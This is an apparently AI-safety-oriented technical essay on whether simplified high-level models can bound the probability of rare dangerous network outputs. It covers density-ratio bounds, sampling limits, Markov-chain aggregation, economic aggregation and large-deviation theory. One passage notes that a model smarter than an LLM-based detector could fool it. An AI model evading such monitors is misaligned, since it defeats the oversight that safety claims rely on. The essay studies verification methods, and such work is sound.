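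Letting r grow without limit turns the exponent into 1 and the divergence into the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two models. The result is the density-ratio bound:

p ≤ c × q

where c is the most by which any outcome is likelier in the network than in the high-level model. If c is 1.01, the true probability is at most 1% above the predicted one, whether q is one in ten or 10⁻¹⁸. Of the bounds on outcome distributions discussed here, only this one keeps the same relative accuracy for every event.

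This bound on the probability ratio, c, is also by far the hardest to obtain. c is infinite if the network can produce even one outcome that the high-level model can't. Small differences also compound over a long answer, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token is at most 1% likelier in the network than in the high-level model, a text of 1,000 tokens can be up to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. Keeping c at 2 for the whole text would require a limit of about 0.07% per token.

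If a density ratio compares only outcomes, even a perfect ratio supports only a claim about frequency, because two models can produce each outcome equally often and still differ on every dangerous message. A claim about recognizing dangerous messages needs a bound that covers pairs of inputs and outcomes.

### The sampling problem

A developer using p ≤ q + δ to support a claim of one in a million has to show that δ is below one in a million. The obvious way is to draw random inputs and compare the two verdicts. If the true disagreement rate is δ, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n comparisons is (1 − δ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nδ), which falls to 5% when nδ is about 3. So after n comparisons without a disagreement, the developer can say with 95% confidence that δ is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

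By this rule, 3,000 comparisons with no disagreements are enough to establish 99.9% agreement, but showing that the disagreement rate is below one in a million takes about three million. A single disagreement among those three million would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

Each of these comparisons includes a run of the network, so the developer could have checked the three million outputs for poison recipes. If there were none, the developer could have concluded with the same confidence that p itself is below one in a million. This direct test needs no abstraction, and its limit doesn't have q added to it, so for a single event on a single input distribution it seems more informative than a sampled disagreement rate.

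The threshold calculation avoided this only by assuming normal errors, which let it reach 4.0 in a million from little more than a standard deviation. A sample of 10,000 messages would determine the standard deviation to within about 1%, but the largest error in the sample would usually be near 0.4. The developer would probably never have seen an error above 0.5, and would be relying on the normal curve to estimate how common such errors are. If the rule leaves out a component that acts only on questions inside computer code, there is no reason to expect the errors to follow the curve that far.

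A defender of the abstraction can reply that one fidelity test covers many events. If the two models agree on the whole high-level state, not just on one verdict, the same δ applies to every event the high-level variables can describe. Dupuis and colleagues make a similar point about their inequalities, where one calculation covers all events above a chosen level of rarity without a new simulation for each.

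The saving is smaller than it sounds, because a developer who tests the network directly can store the outputs and check them for a thousand different dangers. Showing with 95% confidence that all thousand probabilities are at most one in a million takes about 9.9 million clean samples instead of three million. Agreement on the whole state is also harder to achieve than agreement on a verdict, so δ will usually be larger.

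A better argument for the abstraction is that a fidelity test doesn't need a detector for the danger. With sampling, someone has to recognise a working poison recipe among three million outputs, and subtler harms are harder to spot. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector made from several language models, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. A fidelity test only subtracts one score from another. Someone must still decide that a high score means danger, though, and if the score measures the wrong thing, the abstraction and the network can agree perfectly while the network writes poison recipes.

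The most promising reply is that fidelity may come from a proof instead of a sample. A proof that the scores never differ by more than β covers inputs that nobody has tried, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. Knowing the structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

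The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Three million samples couldn't reliably distinguish these cases, because they would contain only about three catastrophes even if the conditions always occurred together, and might contain none. The developer therefore has to use the network's weights to show that the conditions are independent.

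### Different inputs and repeated use

A value of p holds for one input distribution. If the distribution changes, let w(x) be the new probability of an input x divided by the old one. Wu and Hilton use such ratios to sample dangerous inputs more often than they naturally occur and then correct for having done so. The same identity shows what happens to the event:

new p = old p × (average of w(x) over the dangerous inputs)

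If no input becomes more than W times as likely, the new p is at most W times the old one. Suppose questions inside blocks of code go from 0.001% to 1% of all messages, with the mix of such questions unchanged, so that W is 1,000. If all the danger comes from these questions, p rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and if none of it does, p doesn't rise.

The high-level model is useful here, because the developer can recalculate its prediction for the new inputs. Only the disagreement rate then needs the multiplier:

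new p ≤ new q + W × δ

This protects against moderate changes. A limit on the average change in the inputs is much weaker, for the same reason as before. A shift with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats can raise p from one in a million to about 1,570 in a million. An attacker who knows one dangerous message can raise p to 1 by sending only that message. If the new inputs include messages that had zero probability before, W is infinite and the old measurement gives no limit.

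Repeated use raises the chance that the event happens at least once. Over N independent uses, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is never more than N × p. With p at one in a million, a million uses give a 63% chance of at least one event. To keep the chance below 1% over a billion uses, p has to be below about 10⁻¹¹, and if the developer also wants to allow for a thousandfold shift in the inputs, 10⁻¹⁴. Establishing even the first of these figures by direct testing would take about 300 billion clean samples.

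The limit N × p holds even when the events aren't independent. When many people copy the same dangerous message from one another, the events cluster, so the chance of no events is higher than the formula gives, although the expected number stays at N × p. Large-scale use therefore demands a very accurate abstraction, because a disagreement rate of 0.001 over a billion uses allows a million dangerous events that the high-level model doesn't predict.

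The table below gives the strongest claim each type of bound supports on a fixed input distribution. The rows on score errors use the example with a threshold of 5, where q is 0.29 in a million. In the other rows, q is one in a million.

| Type of bound | Example | Largest possible p, per million | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score error (α) | 0.08 | 29,000 | Frequency, for common events only |
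| Disagreement rate (δ) | 0.001 | 1,001 | Frequency, down to about δ |
| Tail error | 0.57 in a million beyond β = 0.5 | 4.0 | Frequency, down to about the tail error |
| Worst-case score error | 0.5 | 3.4 | Absence, if the rule's score never exceeds t − 0.5; recognition, with the alarm at t − 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.01 nats | 1,570 | Frequency, far above q |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.01 | 101 | Frequency, down to about 0.1 × √q |
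| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 0.01 | 3.1 | Frequency, within a factor that grows slowly as q falls |
| Density ratio | 1.01 | 1.01 | Frequency, within 1% of q at any rarity |

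## Nearly decomposable systems

A density-ratio bound stays accurate for rare events, but people who simplify a large system usually have a weaker guarantee. Probably the best-known one comes from Simon and Ando's work on near-decomposability, the property of a system whose parts interact strongly within blocks and weakly between them. Their theorem limits the absolute error of the simplified model, so a model can satisfy the bound and still get the probability of a rare event wrong by a factor of a thousand.

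### Weakly linked blocks

Simon (1962) illustrates the idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In Simon's example, neighbouring cubicles in the same room exchange heat at a rate of 100 units per degree of temperature difference, and cubicles in different rooms at 1 or 2. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room is nearly even after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

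Simon concludes that each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as the average temperature of a room. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures change from then on.

Simon also gives a reason to expect such systems in nature. Two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever its maker puts it down. One assembles the whole watch in a single run, while the other makes stable subassemblies of about ten parts and then combines them. If there is a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimates that the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long as the second to finish a watch. By the same logic, complex things have had time to evolve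 mainly when they could form from stable pieces.

Near-decomposability is a demanding condition. Simon says it holds for "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable", and for fewer still if the links between blocks have to be very weak. He qualifies even one of his main examples, the economy, because consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. Whether trained networks have this structure has to be tested empirically. The watchmaker argument doesn't settle it, since training adjusts all of a network's weights together.

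### The Simon–Ando theorem

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a combination of two simpler systems, a set of independent blocks and an aggregate system with one variable per block.

For a Markov chain, the starting point is the transition matrix P, a table that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, write the matrix of a nearly decomposable system as

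P = P* + εC

where P* contains only transitions inside blocks, ε is the coupling strength, and C records where the links between blocks are and how large they are relative to one another. Each row of a transition matrix has to add up to 1, so any probability that leaks out of a block in P must go back somewhere inside that block in P*. The simplest choice is to let the chain stay where it is.

The system then goes through four stages. Each block first moves towards its own equilibrium as if the others didn't exist, then reaches it. The blocks then slowly exchange probability while the proportions inside each one stay nearly fixed, until the whole system reaches equilibrium. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same process using the powers of P, which give the probabilities after many steps. After fairly few steps, it hardly matters which state within a block the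 chain started in, but the starting block matters for much longer.

The abstraction only works if the blocks settle internally much faster than they exchange probability. The eigenvalues of the transition matrix give these speeds. Each eigenvalue other than 1 belongs to a pattern of deviation from equilibrium, which is multiplied by that eigenvalue at every step. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at each step, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.999 takes about 700 steps to halve. If the blocks were separate, each would contribute one eigenvalue of exactly 1. Weak coupling leaves one of these at 1 and moves the others slightly below it, and those others determine how slowly the blocks exchange probability. The remaining eigenvalues describe how the blocks settle internally, and they have to be clearly smaller in absolute value.

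Iwasaki and Bhandari state the condition for systems that change continuously, in which each pattern decays at its own rate. The slowest pattern in each block must decay more slowly than the faster patterns in all blocks. In their example, four species form two pairs, with coefficients of up to 50 within a pair and at most 0.003 between pairs. The slow patterns decay at rates of about 0.6 and 2.6, and the fast ones at about 47 and 50. Once the fast patterns have died out, one species makes up about 32% of its pair, and two equations for the pair totals can replace the original four. A block with two slow patterns would need two variables in the aggregate model.

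### How large the error is

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how accurate the approximation is for Markov chains. The accuracy depends on the largest coupling ε, on the conditioning of the blocks (how much their equilibria and eigenvectors change when their entries change slightly), and on how hard the blocks are to split into smaller ones. For given blocks, the error is of order ε, so halving a small ε roughly halves the error (*Near complete decomposability*, 1997).

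At every step, the weak links between blocks move a little probability into some of a block's states and out of others. This adds a constant amount per step to any given pattern in the block, while the existing pattern shrinks to λ times its size, where λ is its eigenvalue. The pattern therefore levels off at the amount added per step divided by 1 − λ. A block that almost splits in two has an eigenvalue close to 1, so even a weak link can distort it badly.

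For example, suppose a block has two states, a and b. Probability always enters at a, and it leaves from b with a chance of 0.001 per step. If the chain swaps between a and b with probability 0.5, λ is 0 and a holds 50.05% of the block's probability, close to the 50% it would hold in isolation. If the swap probability is 0.01, λ is 0.98 and a holds 52.4%. The distortion is nearly fifty times as large in the second case, even though the coupling is the same.

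Courtois uses the same reasoning to derive a better estimate, with an error of order ε², from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the blocks. In outline, a researcher solves the blocks separately, uses the result to estimate how much probability the weak links carry into and out of each state, and adds the resulting corrections to the first answer. When ε is 0.001, the error is typically around one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

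In *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, Dayar and Stewart show how to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability of each block, but find that these generally aren't tight. The bounds are also for whole blocks, while a dangerous event may be a single rare state inside one.

### A thousandfold error in a rare state

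The following chain has four states. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.998999 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Block A contains states 1 and 2, and block B contains states 3 and 4. The chain can move between blocks only from state 2 to state 4 and from state 3 to state 1, each with probability 0.001, so ε is 0.001. State 4 represents the dangerous event, and the goal is to find its share, the long-run fraction of time the chain spends there.

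Aggregation first isolates the blocks by returning the 0.001 that leaks from each of states 2 and 3 to the state it left. In block A, the chain then moves from 1 to 2 with the same probability as from 2 to 1, so each state has half of the block's probability. In block B, the chain moves from 3 to 4 about once in a million steps and returns immediately, so state 4 has about a millionth of the block's probability.

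The next step treats each block as a single variable. The chain leaves A with probability 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 per step and leaves B with probability almost exactly 0.001. In equilibrium the two flows are equal, so A has two thirds of the total probability and B has one third. The predicted share of state 4 is a third of a millionth, or about 3 in ten million.

The chain is small enough to solve exactly. In equilibrium, as much probability enters each state as leaves it. Writing x₁ to x₄ for the shares, this gives

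- for state 2: 0.5x₁ = 0.501x₂, so x₁ = 1.002x₂
- for state 3: x₄ = 0.001001x₃
- for state 4: x₄ = 0.001x₂ + 0.000001x₃

The last two equations together give x₃ = x₂ and therefore x₄ = 0.001001x₂. The shares must add up to 1, so 3.003001x₂ = 1.

| State | True share | Share from aggregation | Aggregation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33367 | 0.33333 | 0.1% too low |
| 2 | 0.33300 | 0.33333 | 0.1% too high |
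| 3 | 0.33300 | 0.33333 | 0.1% too high |
| 4 | 0.00033333 | 0.00000033333 | 1,000 times too low |

The true share of state 4 is about 3 in ten thousand, yet all four absolute errors are about 0.00033, a third of ε, which is consistent with the theory. The time scales are also almost ideal. The slow eigenvalue is 0.9985 and the two fast ones are at most about 0.001 in magnitude, so each block settles almost at once, while probability takes hundreds of steps to move between blocks.

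The prediction fails because the chain reaches the rare state mainly through the weak link between the blocks. States 2 and 3 are equally common, but the chance of moving to state 4 is a thousand times higher from state 2. Of every 1,001 arrivals in state 4, 1,000 come from block A, and the calculation for block B alone omits them. A direct test of block B could be just as misleading. If a researcher puts the chain in state 3 and looks one step later, the chance of finding it in state 4 is one in a million, which matches the calculation for block B alone. The chance rises only as the chain becomes more likely to be in block A.

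In this chain, the true share exceeds the predicted one by a factor of roughly

1 + (probability of each weak link) / (probability of moving from 3 to 4)

Getting state 4 right to within 10% would require the weak links to have probabilities below about one in ten million. So the coupling has to be small compared with the rarest transition that matters inside the block, not just compared with 1. Hartfiel's description of the theorem comes close to requiring this, since every entry in its blocks is larger than the coupling. But a block with a very rare state will often contain some very small entries.

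One way to correct this estimate is to apply the ε² correction, which adds the 0.000333 that the weak link carries into state 4 at every step and leaves the estimate only 0.1% too high. The correction would be much less reliable for a state with a share of one in a billion, because an error of order ε² could be a thousand times larger than that share.

Another option is to return the leaked probability to the state where the chain re-enters the block. If the 0.001 that leaves state 3 goes back to state 4, and the leak from state 2 goes back to state 1, all four shares are exactly right. *On censored Markov chains, best augmentations and aggregation/disaggregation procedures* looks for the best way to return leaked probability using only the transitions inside a block. But those transitions don't determine where the chain re-enters the block, so the exact repair needs information about the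 rest of the chain.

The simplest repair is to merge only states 1 and 2 and give state 4 its own variable. The estimate is then 0.07% too high. But a researcher has to know that the rare state exists and matters before choosing the variables.

### Keeping relative errors small

A more general remedy is to control the relative error of every transition. This is the approach of O'Cinneide (1993), in *Entrywise perturbation theory and error analysis for Markov chains*. Take two chains that allow exactly the same transitions, and suppose that no probability of moving between two different states differs by more than a factor f. With s states, no state's share can then differ by more than a factor of

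f^(2(s − 1))

The reason is that each share is a sum of products of s − 1 transition probabilities, divided by the total of such sums for all the states. The sum on top can grow by at most f^(s − 1), and the total underneath can shrink by at most the same factor. The formula contains no subtractions, so large terms can't cancel and leave a small result with a big relative error. (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains*, print the exponent as s, but this is too small for some chains with three states in a row.)

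If every transition in a four-state chain is accurate to within 1%, each state's share is off by a factor of at most 1.01⁶, or about 6%, however small the share is. This is a density-ratio bound on the states, with c ≈ 1.06.

Small relative errors in the transition probabilities change the shares much less than small absolute errors can. Increasing the probability of moving from 1 to 2 by 1%, from 0.5 to 0.505, raises state 4's share by only 0.3%, even though the increase of 0.005 is 15 times as large as that whole share. Stewart (1992), in *On the Perturbation of Markov Chains with Nearly Transient States*, proves a general result of this kind for rarely visited states. Increasing the probability of moving from 2 to 4 by 0.0005 raises block B's share from 33% to 43%, because it makes the weak link 50% stronger. *Blockwise Perturbation Theory for Markov Chains* (1998) concludes that the shares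 in nearly decomposable chains are generally sensitive to arbitrary small errors but insensitive to small relative errors in each block.

O'Cinneide's result does not cover the isolated-block calculation, because setting the weak links to zero is an infinite relative error, however small the links were. Thiede and colleagues extend the theory to such deletions. For a transition from i to j, they calculate the chance that a chain starting in i reaches j before returning to i, using only transitions that are certain to remain. Deleting one small transition changes any state's share by at most about the transition's probability divided by this chance. Their bounds are within a factor of two of the best possible of this form.

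In the four-state chain, a researcher can safely delete the transition from 3 to 4, which is inside a block. The chain still gets from 3 to 4 through states 1 and 2 with a chance of 0.001, so the shares change by at most about 0.000001/0.001, or 0.1%. Deleting the weak link between the blocks, from 2 to 4, leaves no route from 2 to 4. The chance is then zero, the formula gives no limit on the change, and the shares of states 3 and 4 fall to zero. The division into blocks suggests the opposite, that the weak link is the safer one to delete.

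Calculating all these chances takes about as much work as calculating the shares themselves. A direct calculation is therefore feasible for a chain whose states someone can list, but not for a system with as many possible states as a large network. The condition on the transitions is also hard to relax. *Perturbed Markov Chains*, a later extension of O'Cinneide's work, starts from the idea that even large errors in rarely visited states shouldn't affect the overall distribution much. This is true of the common states, but if the chain left state 4 with probability 0.5 instead of 1, the share of state 4 would double, while the other shares would barely change.

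Transition probabilities are sometimes much easier to estimate with good relative accuracy than the probability of the rare state itself. As in ARC's example of three independent conditions, a researcher who can start the chain in any state can measure each unlikely transition separately instead of waiting for all of them to happen in succession.

### From blocks to causal models

Yumi Iwasaki and Simon connected near-decomposability to causal models in their 1994 work on causality and model abstraction. Weinberger explains the connection in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, using their example of a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. The depth of the water determines the pressure at the bottom, which together with the size of the drain determines the outflow. These effects are almost immediate, but the depth changes slowly, at a rate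 that depends on the difference between inflow and outflow.

Enlarging the drain raises the outflow at once. The water level then falls, which reduces the pressure until the outflow equals the inflow again. A causal model of the short run therefore needs an arrow from drain size to outflow. A model of the equilibrium must omit that arrow, because the inflow alone determines the final outflow. Each model correctly predicts the effect of enlarging the drain only on its own time scale.

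Iwasaki (1988) described two ways to simplify a nearly decomposable system. A modeller can assume that a fast mechanism has already reached equilibrium, or treat a slow variable as a constant set outside the model. These correspond to the two parts of the Simon–Ando theorem, that blocks settle quickly and that the links between them hardly matter in the short run. Iwasaki adds that the second simplification is reasonable only when the rest of the model has a negligible influence on the variable.

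In a nearly decomposable system, it also matters less how someone carries out a high-level intervention, such as setting a room's average temperature by superheating one corner. If heat spreads quickly within the room, then after a few hours the room behaves as if someone had warmed it evenly, and a model with one temperature per room correctly predicts temperatures in the rest of the building. But that model can't predict whether the hot corner will start a fire before the heat spreads.

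Slow effects can also add up. In *Reasoning with multiple abstraction models* (1990), Iwasaki describes a block that slides back and forth on a table. A model of single slides can ignore the wear on the table, but it then predicts that the block will stay at the same height forever. After more than a thousand slides, the surface has worn down and the block has started to sink. Iwasaki proposes a separate model for each time scale, where height in the fast model means distance from the height that the slow model predicts. The modeller must first identify wear as a process worth modelling, even though its effect on any single slide is too small to notice.

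## Aggregation from micro to macro, and why it can fail in the tails

One temperature per room is enough to describe Simon's building because heat spreads quickly within a room. Economists who work with totals usually can't rely on a similar process, because income doesn't even out between households. They have instead asked when a total follows its own rule regardless of how its parts behave.

### When totals follow their own rule

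Suppose one household spends 90% of any extra income and another spends 50%. Moving $10 from the first household to the second leaves total income unchanged but lowers total spending by $4, so no formula can predict total spending from total income alone. If household 1 spends a₁ + b₁y₁ out of an income of y₁, and household 2 spends a₂ + b₂y₂, the total is

(a₁ + a₂) + b₁y₁ + b₂y₂

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, total spending depends only on total income. The same is true if the households always receive the same shares of total income. With shares of 30% and 70%, total spending rises by 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 dollars for each extra dollar of income.

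Economists call this perfect aggregation, and Theil's *Linear aggregation of economic relations* (1954) devotes a chapter to it. *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse, 1989) proposes a statistical test that covers both equal coefficients and stable shares. Equal coefficients are safer to rely on, because a rule based on them stays correct however income is redistributed. The 62 cents depends on stable shares, so it becomes wrong as soon as the shares change, even though neither household behaves any differently.

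The economist William Gorman showed that, when prices can change, total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if each consumer's spending on each good rises linearly with income, with the same slope for everyone. In *Gorman revisited*, Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013) tested this condition on a panel of Spanish households and strongly rejected it, mainly because extra income was worth different amounts to different households. The characteristics that economists usually control for didn't seem to explain these differences.

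Using more complex aggregates than sums helps only to a limited extent. According to a theorem by André Nataf, which van Daal and Merkies (1985) trace in *The Problem of Aggregation of Individual Economic Relations*, consistent aggregates exist if and only if every relation can be rescaled into a sum of separate terms, one for each variable. For example, suppose each firm's output is its labour times its capital. Two firms that each have 2 units of labour and 2 of capital produce 8 in total. If one has 1 unit of each and the other has 3 of each, they produce 10 from the same totals. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so an exact rule exists, but it links the product of the firms' outputs, which is rarely the quantity of interest, to the products of their inputs.

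An aggregate can also appear to behave in a way that none of its parts do. Van Daal and Merkies describe a 1969 study of American data which found that total consumption responded to a uniform rise in prices, wages and wealth, even though such a rise shouldn't affect anyone's real spending. The study concluded that consumers suffer from "money illusion". But adding up consumers who all lack the illusion and differ only in their other parameters can produce the same pattern.

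### When states can be merged

The corresponding condition for Markov chains is lumpability, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell set out in 1960. A group of states can be merged if every state in it has the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. In this chain, states 1 and 2 can be merged because each moves to state 3 with probability 0.1:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
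| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Merging states 1 and 2 gives a chain with two states. The chain moves from the merged state to state 3 with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.6. Both probabilities are exact, however the probability of being in the merged state is divided between states 1 and 2.

Now suppose state 2 moves to state 3 with probability 0.12. The chance of leaving the merged state is then between 0.1 and 0.12, depending on how often the chain is in each of the two states. A researcher who uses 0.11 is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, so the chain is approximately lumpable. As with the four-state chain, a small absolute error does not guarantee an accurate estimate of a rare event's probability.

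### How errors add up over many steps

An abstraction that is slightly wrong at each step may be very wrong after a thousand steps, or hardly worse than after one. Let η be the largest new mismatch that a single step can add, and let λ be the most by which a step can multiply a mismatch that already exists. If the two models start in agreement, then after T steps

mismatch ≤ η × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1))

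If λ is 1, the errors simply add up to Tη. If λ is below 1, the system forgets its past at a fixed rate, and the mismatch never exceeds η/(1 − λ). With η = 0.001 and 100 steps, the limits are very different:

| λ | Limit on the mismatch |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 138 |

For a Markov chain, a natural measure of mismatch is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of states. Running two distributions through the same chain never increases this difference, so λ is at most 1. In the approximately merged chain above, λ is 0.29, and the error stays below 0.01/0.71, or about 0.014, however long the chain runs.

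*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) says that researchers have rarely studied error bounds for cases where states cannot be merged exactly. It shows that one recent bound is tight in general for the distribution after a given number of steps, but not for the long-run distribution.

Forgetting protects predictions about the system's state at a given moment, but not predictions about whether an event has ever happened. Suppose a system enters a dangerous state with probability 0.001 at every step and leaves it at once, while its abstraction never enters that state. At any given moment the two differ by only about 0.001. But over 1,000 steps, the system has a 63% chance of visiting the dangerous state at least once, while the abstraction's chance is still zero. Safety claims are often about whether something ever happens, since nobody can take back a poison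 recipe once the model has written it.

### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation, a method from control engineering, simplifies a system with a guaranteed bound on the error. In such a system, inputs such as the voltage on a motor change internal variables, which determine outputs such as the motor's speed. The method deletes the internal variables that contribute least to the effect of past inputs on future outputs.

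In the simplest case there is one internal variable x, and at each step

new x = 0.9x + b × input, and output = g × x

An input moves the variable x in proportion to b, and x moves the output in proportion to g. The variable's Hankel singular value, which measures how much it carries from inputs to outputs, is |b × g|/(1 − 0.9²). This value is the same for a variable that moves a lot but has a weak effect (b = 1, g = 0.01) and one that barely moves but has a strong effect (b = 0.01, g = 1). A researcher who kept only the variables that move most would delete the second.

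With several internal variables, the engineer first changes coordinates so that each new variable is as easy to move as it is visible in the outputs, and then deletes those with the smallest singular values. The bound is

size of output error ≤ 2 × (sum of discarded Hankel singular values) × size of input

where the size of a sequence is the square root of the sum of its squares. In the one-variable example the singular value is 0.053, so deleting x can cause an output error of at most 0.105 times the size of the input. The true worst case is 0.1, so the bound is nearly exact here.

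This worst-case bound covers every input sequence of finite size, including untested ones. It applies to stable linear systems whose rules don't change over time, when both the full and the reduced model start at rest. It limits the error over the whole sequence, and therefore also the error at any single step. But the limit grows with the combined size of the inputs. Ten thousand inputs of size 1 have a combined size of 100, which raises the limit in the example to 10.5. The bound also covers only the inputs and outputs that the engineer listed at the start. If a dangerous output isn't on the list, the method may delete a variable that affects only that output. Neural networks aren't linear, so the bound doesn't apply directly to a whole network.

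The method can be extremely effective where it applies. *Approximate and Almost-Exact Aggregation in Dynamic Stochastic Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Reiter, 2010) applies tools of this kind from control theory to model economies with between 700 and more than 30,000 variables. The models don't allow exact aggregation, but reduced versions with 50 to 200 variables match them almost to the computer's rounding error. The models are linear in the economy-wide variables, though not in each household's own.

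Reiter also shows that the number of variables needed to predict an economy depends on the inputs, which here are economic shocks. In a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, households can predict the economy very well from a few summary statistics, such as the average amount of capital, when the shocks are changes in technology. They need more variables when the shocks are taxes that directly redistribute wealth.

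Merging states is a more limited method, and it can miss an exact simplification. *A Counterexample to Aggregation Based Model Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (Kotsalis and Shamma, 2011) shows this with hidden Markov models, which are Markov chains whose states are not observed directly but produce visible symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The paper constructs a four-state model that produces every sequence of symbols with the same probability as a two-state model. The two-state model spends 25% of its time in one state and 75% in the other. The four-state model spends 4.5%, 8%, 10.5% and 77% of its time in its states, and no grouping of these adds up to 25%. So a failed attempt to merge states doesn't prove that a system has no simple description.

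### Normal in the middle, wrong in the tail

The sum of many small independent effects is usually close to normally distributed, which is one of the main reasons aggregate models work. The approximation is much less reliable far from the average.

If 100,000 independent events each have a probability of 0.001, the expected number that occur is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The table compares the exact chances of high counts with the normal approximation, which includes the usual half-unit correction for whole numbers.

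| Count | Exact probability | Normal approximation | Approximation is too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 or more | 17% | 17% | 1.0 |
| 120 or more | 2.8% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| 140 or more | 91 in a million | 39 in a million | 2.3 |
| 160 or more | 20 in a billion | 1.3 in a billion | 15 |

The Berry-Esseen theorem guarantees that the normal approximation is off by at most about 0.05 for any such probability here. This bound is on the absolute error, so it isn't useful for the last two rows.

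Large-deviation theory deals with these rows. Its basic result, Cramér's theorem, starts by weighting every possible count S, here by 1.6^S. Counts of 160 or more have a weight of at least 1.6^160, so their probability can't exceed the average weight divided by 1.6^160. Because the events are independent, the average weight is 1.0006^100,000, or about e^60.0. Since 1.6^160 is about e^75.2, the probability is at most e^−15.2, or 250 in a billion.

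This limit is 12 times too high, but unlike the normal approximation, it is guaranteed to be on the safe side. (The number 1.6 gives almost exactly the lowest limit.) Cramér's theorem adds that the exponent is right: as the number of events grows, the probability of exceeding the mean by 60% falls like e^(−nI), where n is the number of events and

I = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

with p = 0.001 and a = 0.0016. The formula has the same form as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between dangerous and safe outcomes. A standard refinement also estimates the factor in front of the exponential, and it gives 21 in a billion, within about 3% of the truth.

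The normal approximation has an exponent of 18.0 where the correct one is 15.2, and this accounts for nearly all of its error. Both exponents grow with the number of events. With a million events and a count of 1,600 or more, they are 180 and 152, and the normal approximation is too low by a factor of about a trillion. So making the system larger improves the approximation at a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, but makes it worse at a fixed percentage above the mean. (Some methods for estimating rare outputs also treat a network's activations as normal, so the same question arises for them.)

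According to the theory, when the count does reach 160, the events typically look as if they were still independent but each had a probability of 0.0016. To estimate correctly how likely that count is, a researcher therefore needs a model that is accurate when the events behave this way, even though they almost never do.

These estimates assume that the events are independent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that some common cause doubles the probability of every event. The standard deviation rises only from 10 to 10.5, which would be easy to overlook, but the chance of 160 or more events rises to about one in a thousand, 50,000 times the earlier figure. Applying Cramér's theorem to the original model would miss this increase just as badly as the normal approximation does.

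### Extinction times

Doering, Sargsyan and Sander (2005), in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, study a case where the aggregate model fails in a less obvious way. In a birth–death process, a population goes up or down by one at a time, at rates that depend on its current size. One of their examples is a disease that people can catch repeatedly. When n of N people are infected, new infections occur at a rate of Rn(1 − n/N) and recoveries at a rate of n. If R is above 1, the number of infected people settles near N(1 − 1/R) and fluctuates randomly around that level, usually for a very long time, until an unusual run of recoveries wipes out the disease.

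Scientists often replace such a process with a diffusion, which treats the population as a continuous quantity with the same average change and variance. The diffusion is much easier to solve, and it might seem to work best for large populations, where a single person makes little difference.

For extinction times, the opposite is true. Doering and colleagues report that with N = 1,000 the diffusion can make the average time to extinction too short by a factor of about ten million. The size of the error depends on R. Their formulas, evaluated at N = 1,000, give these factors:

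| R | Typical number infected | Diffusion's extinction time is too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 333 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 56 |
| 3 | 667 | 7 billion |

With R = 2, the factor is about 1.4 for a population of 100 and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a population of 10,000.

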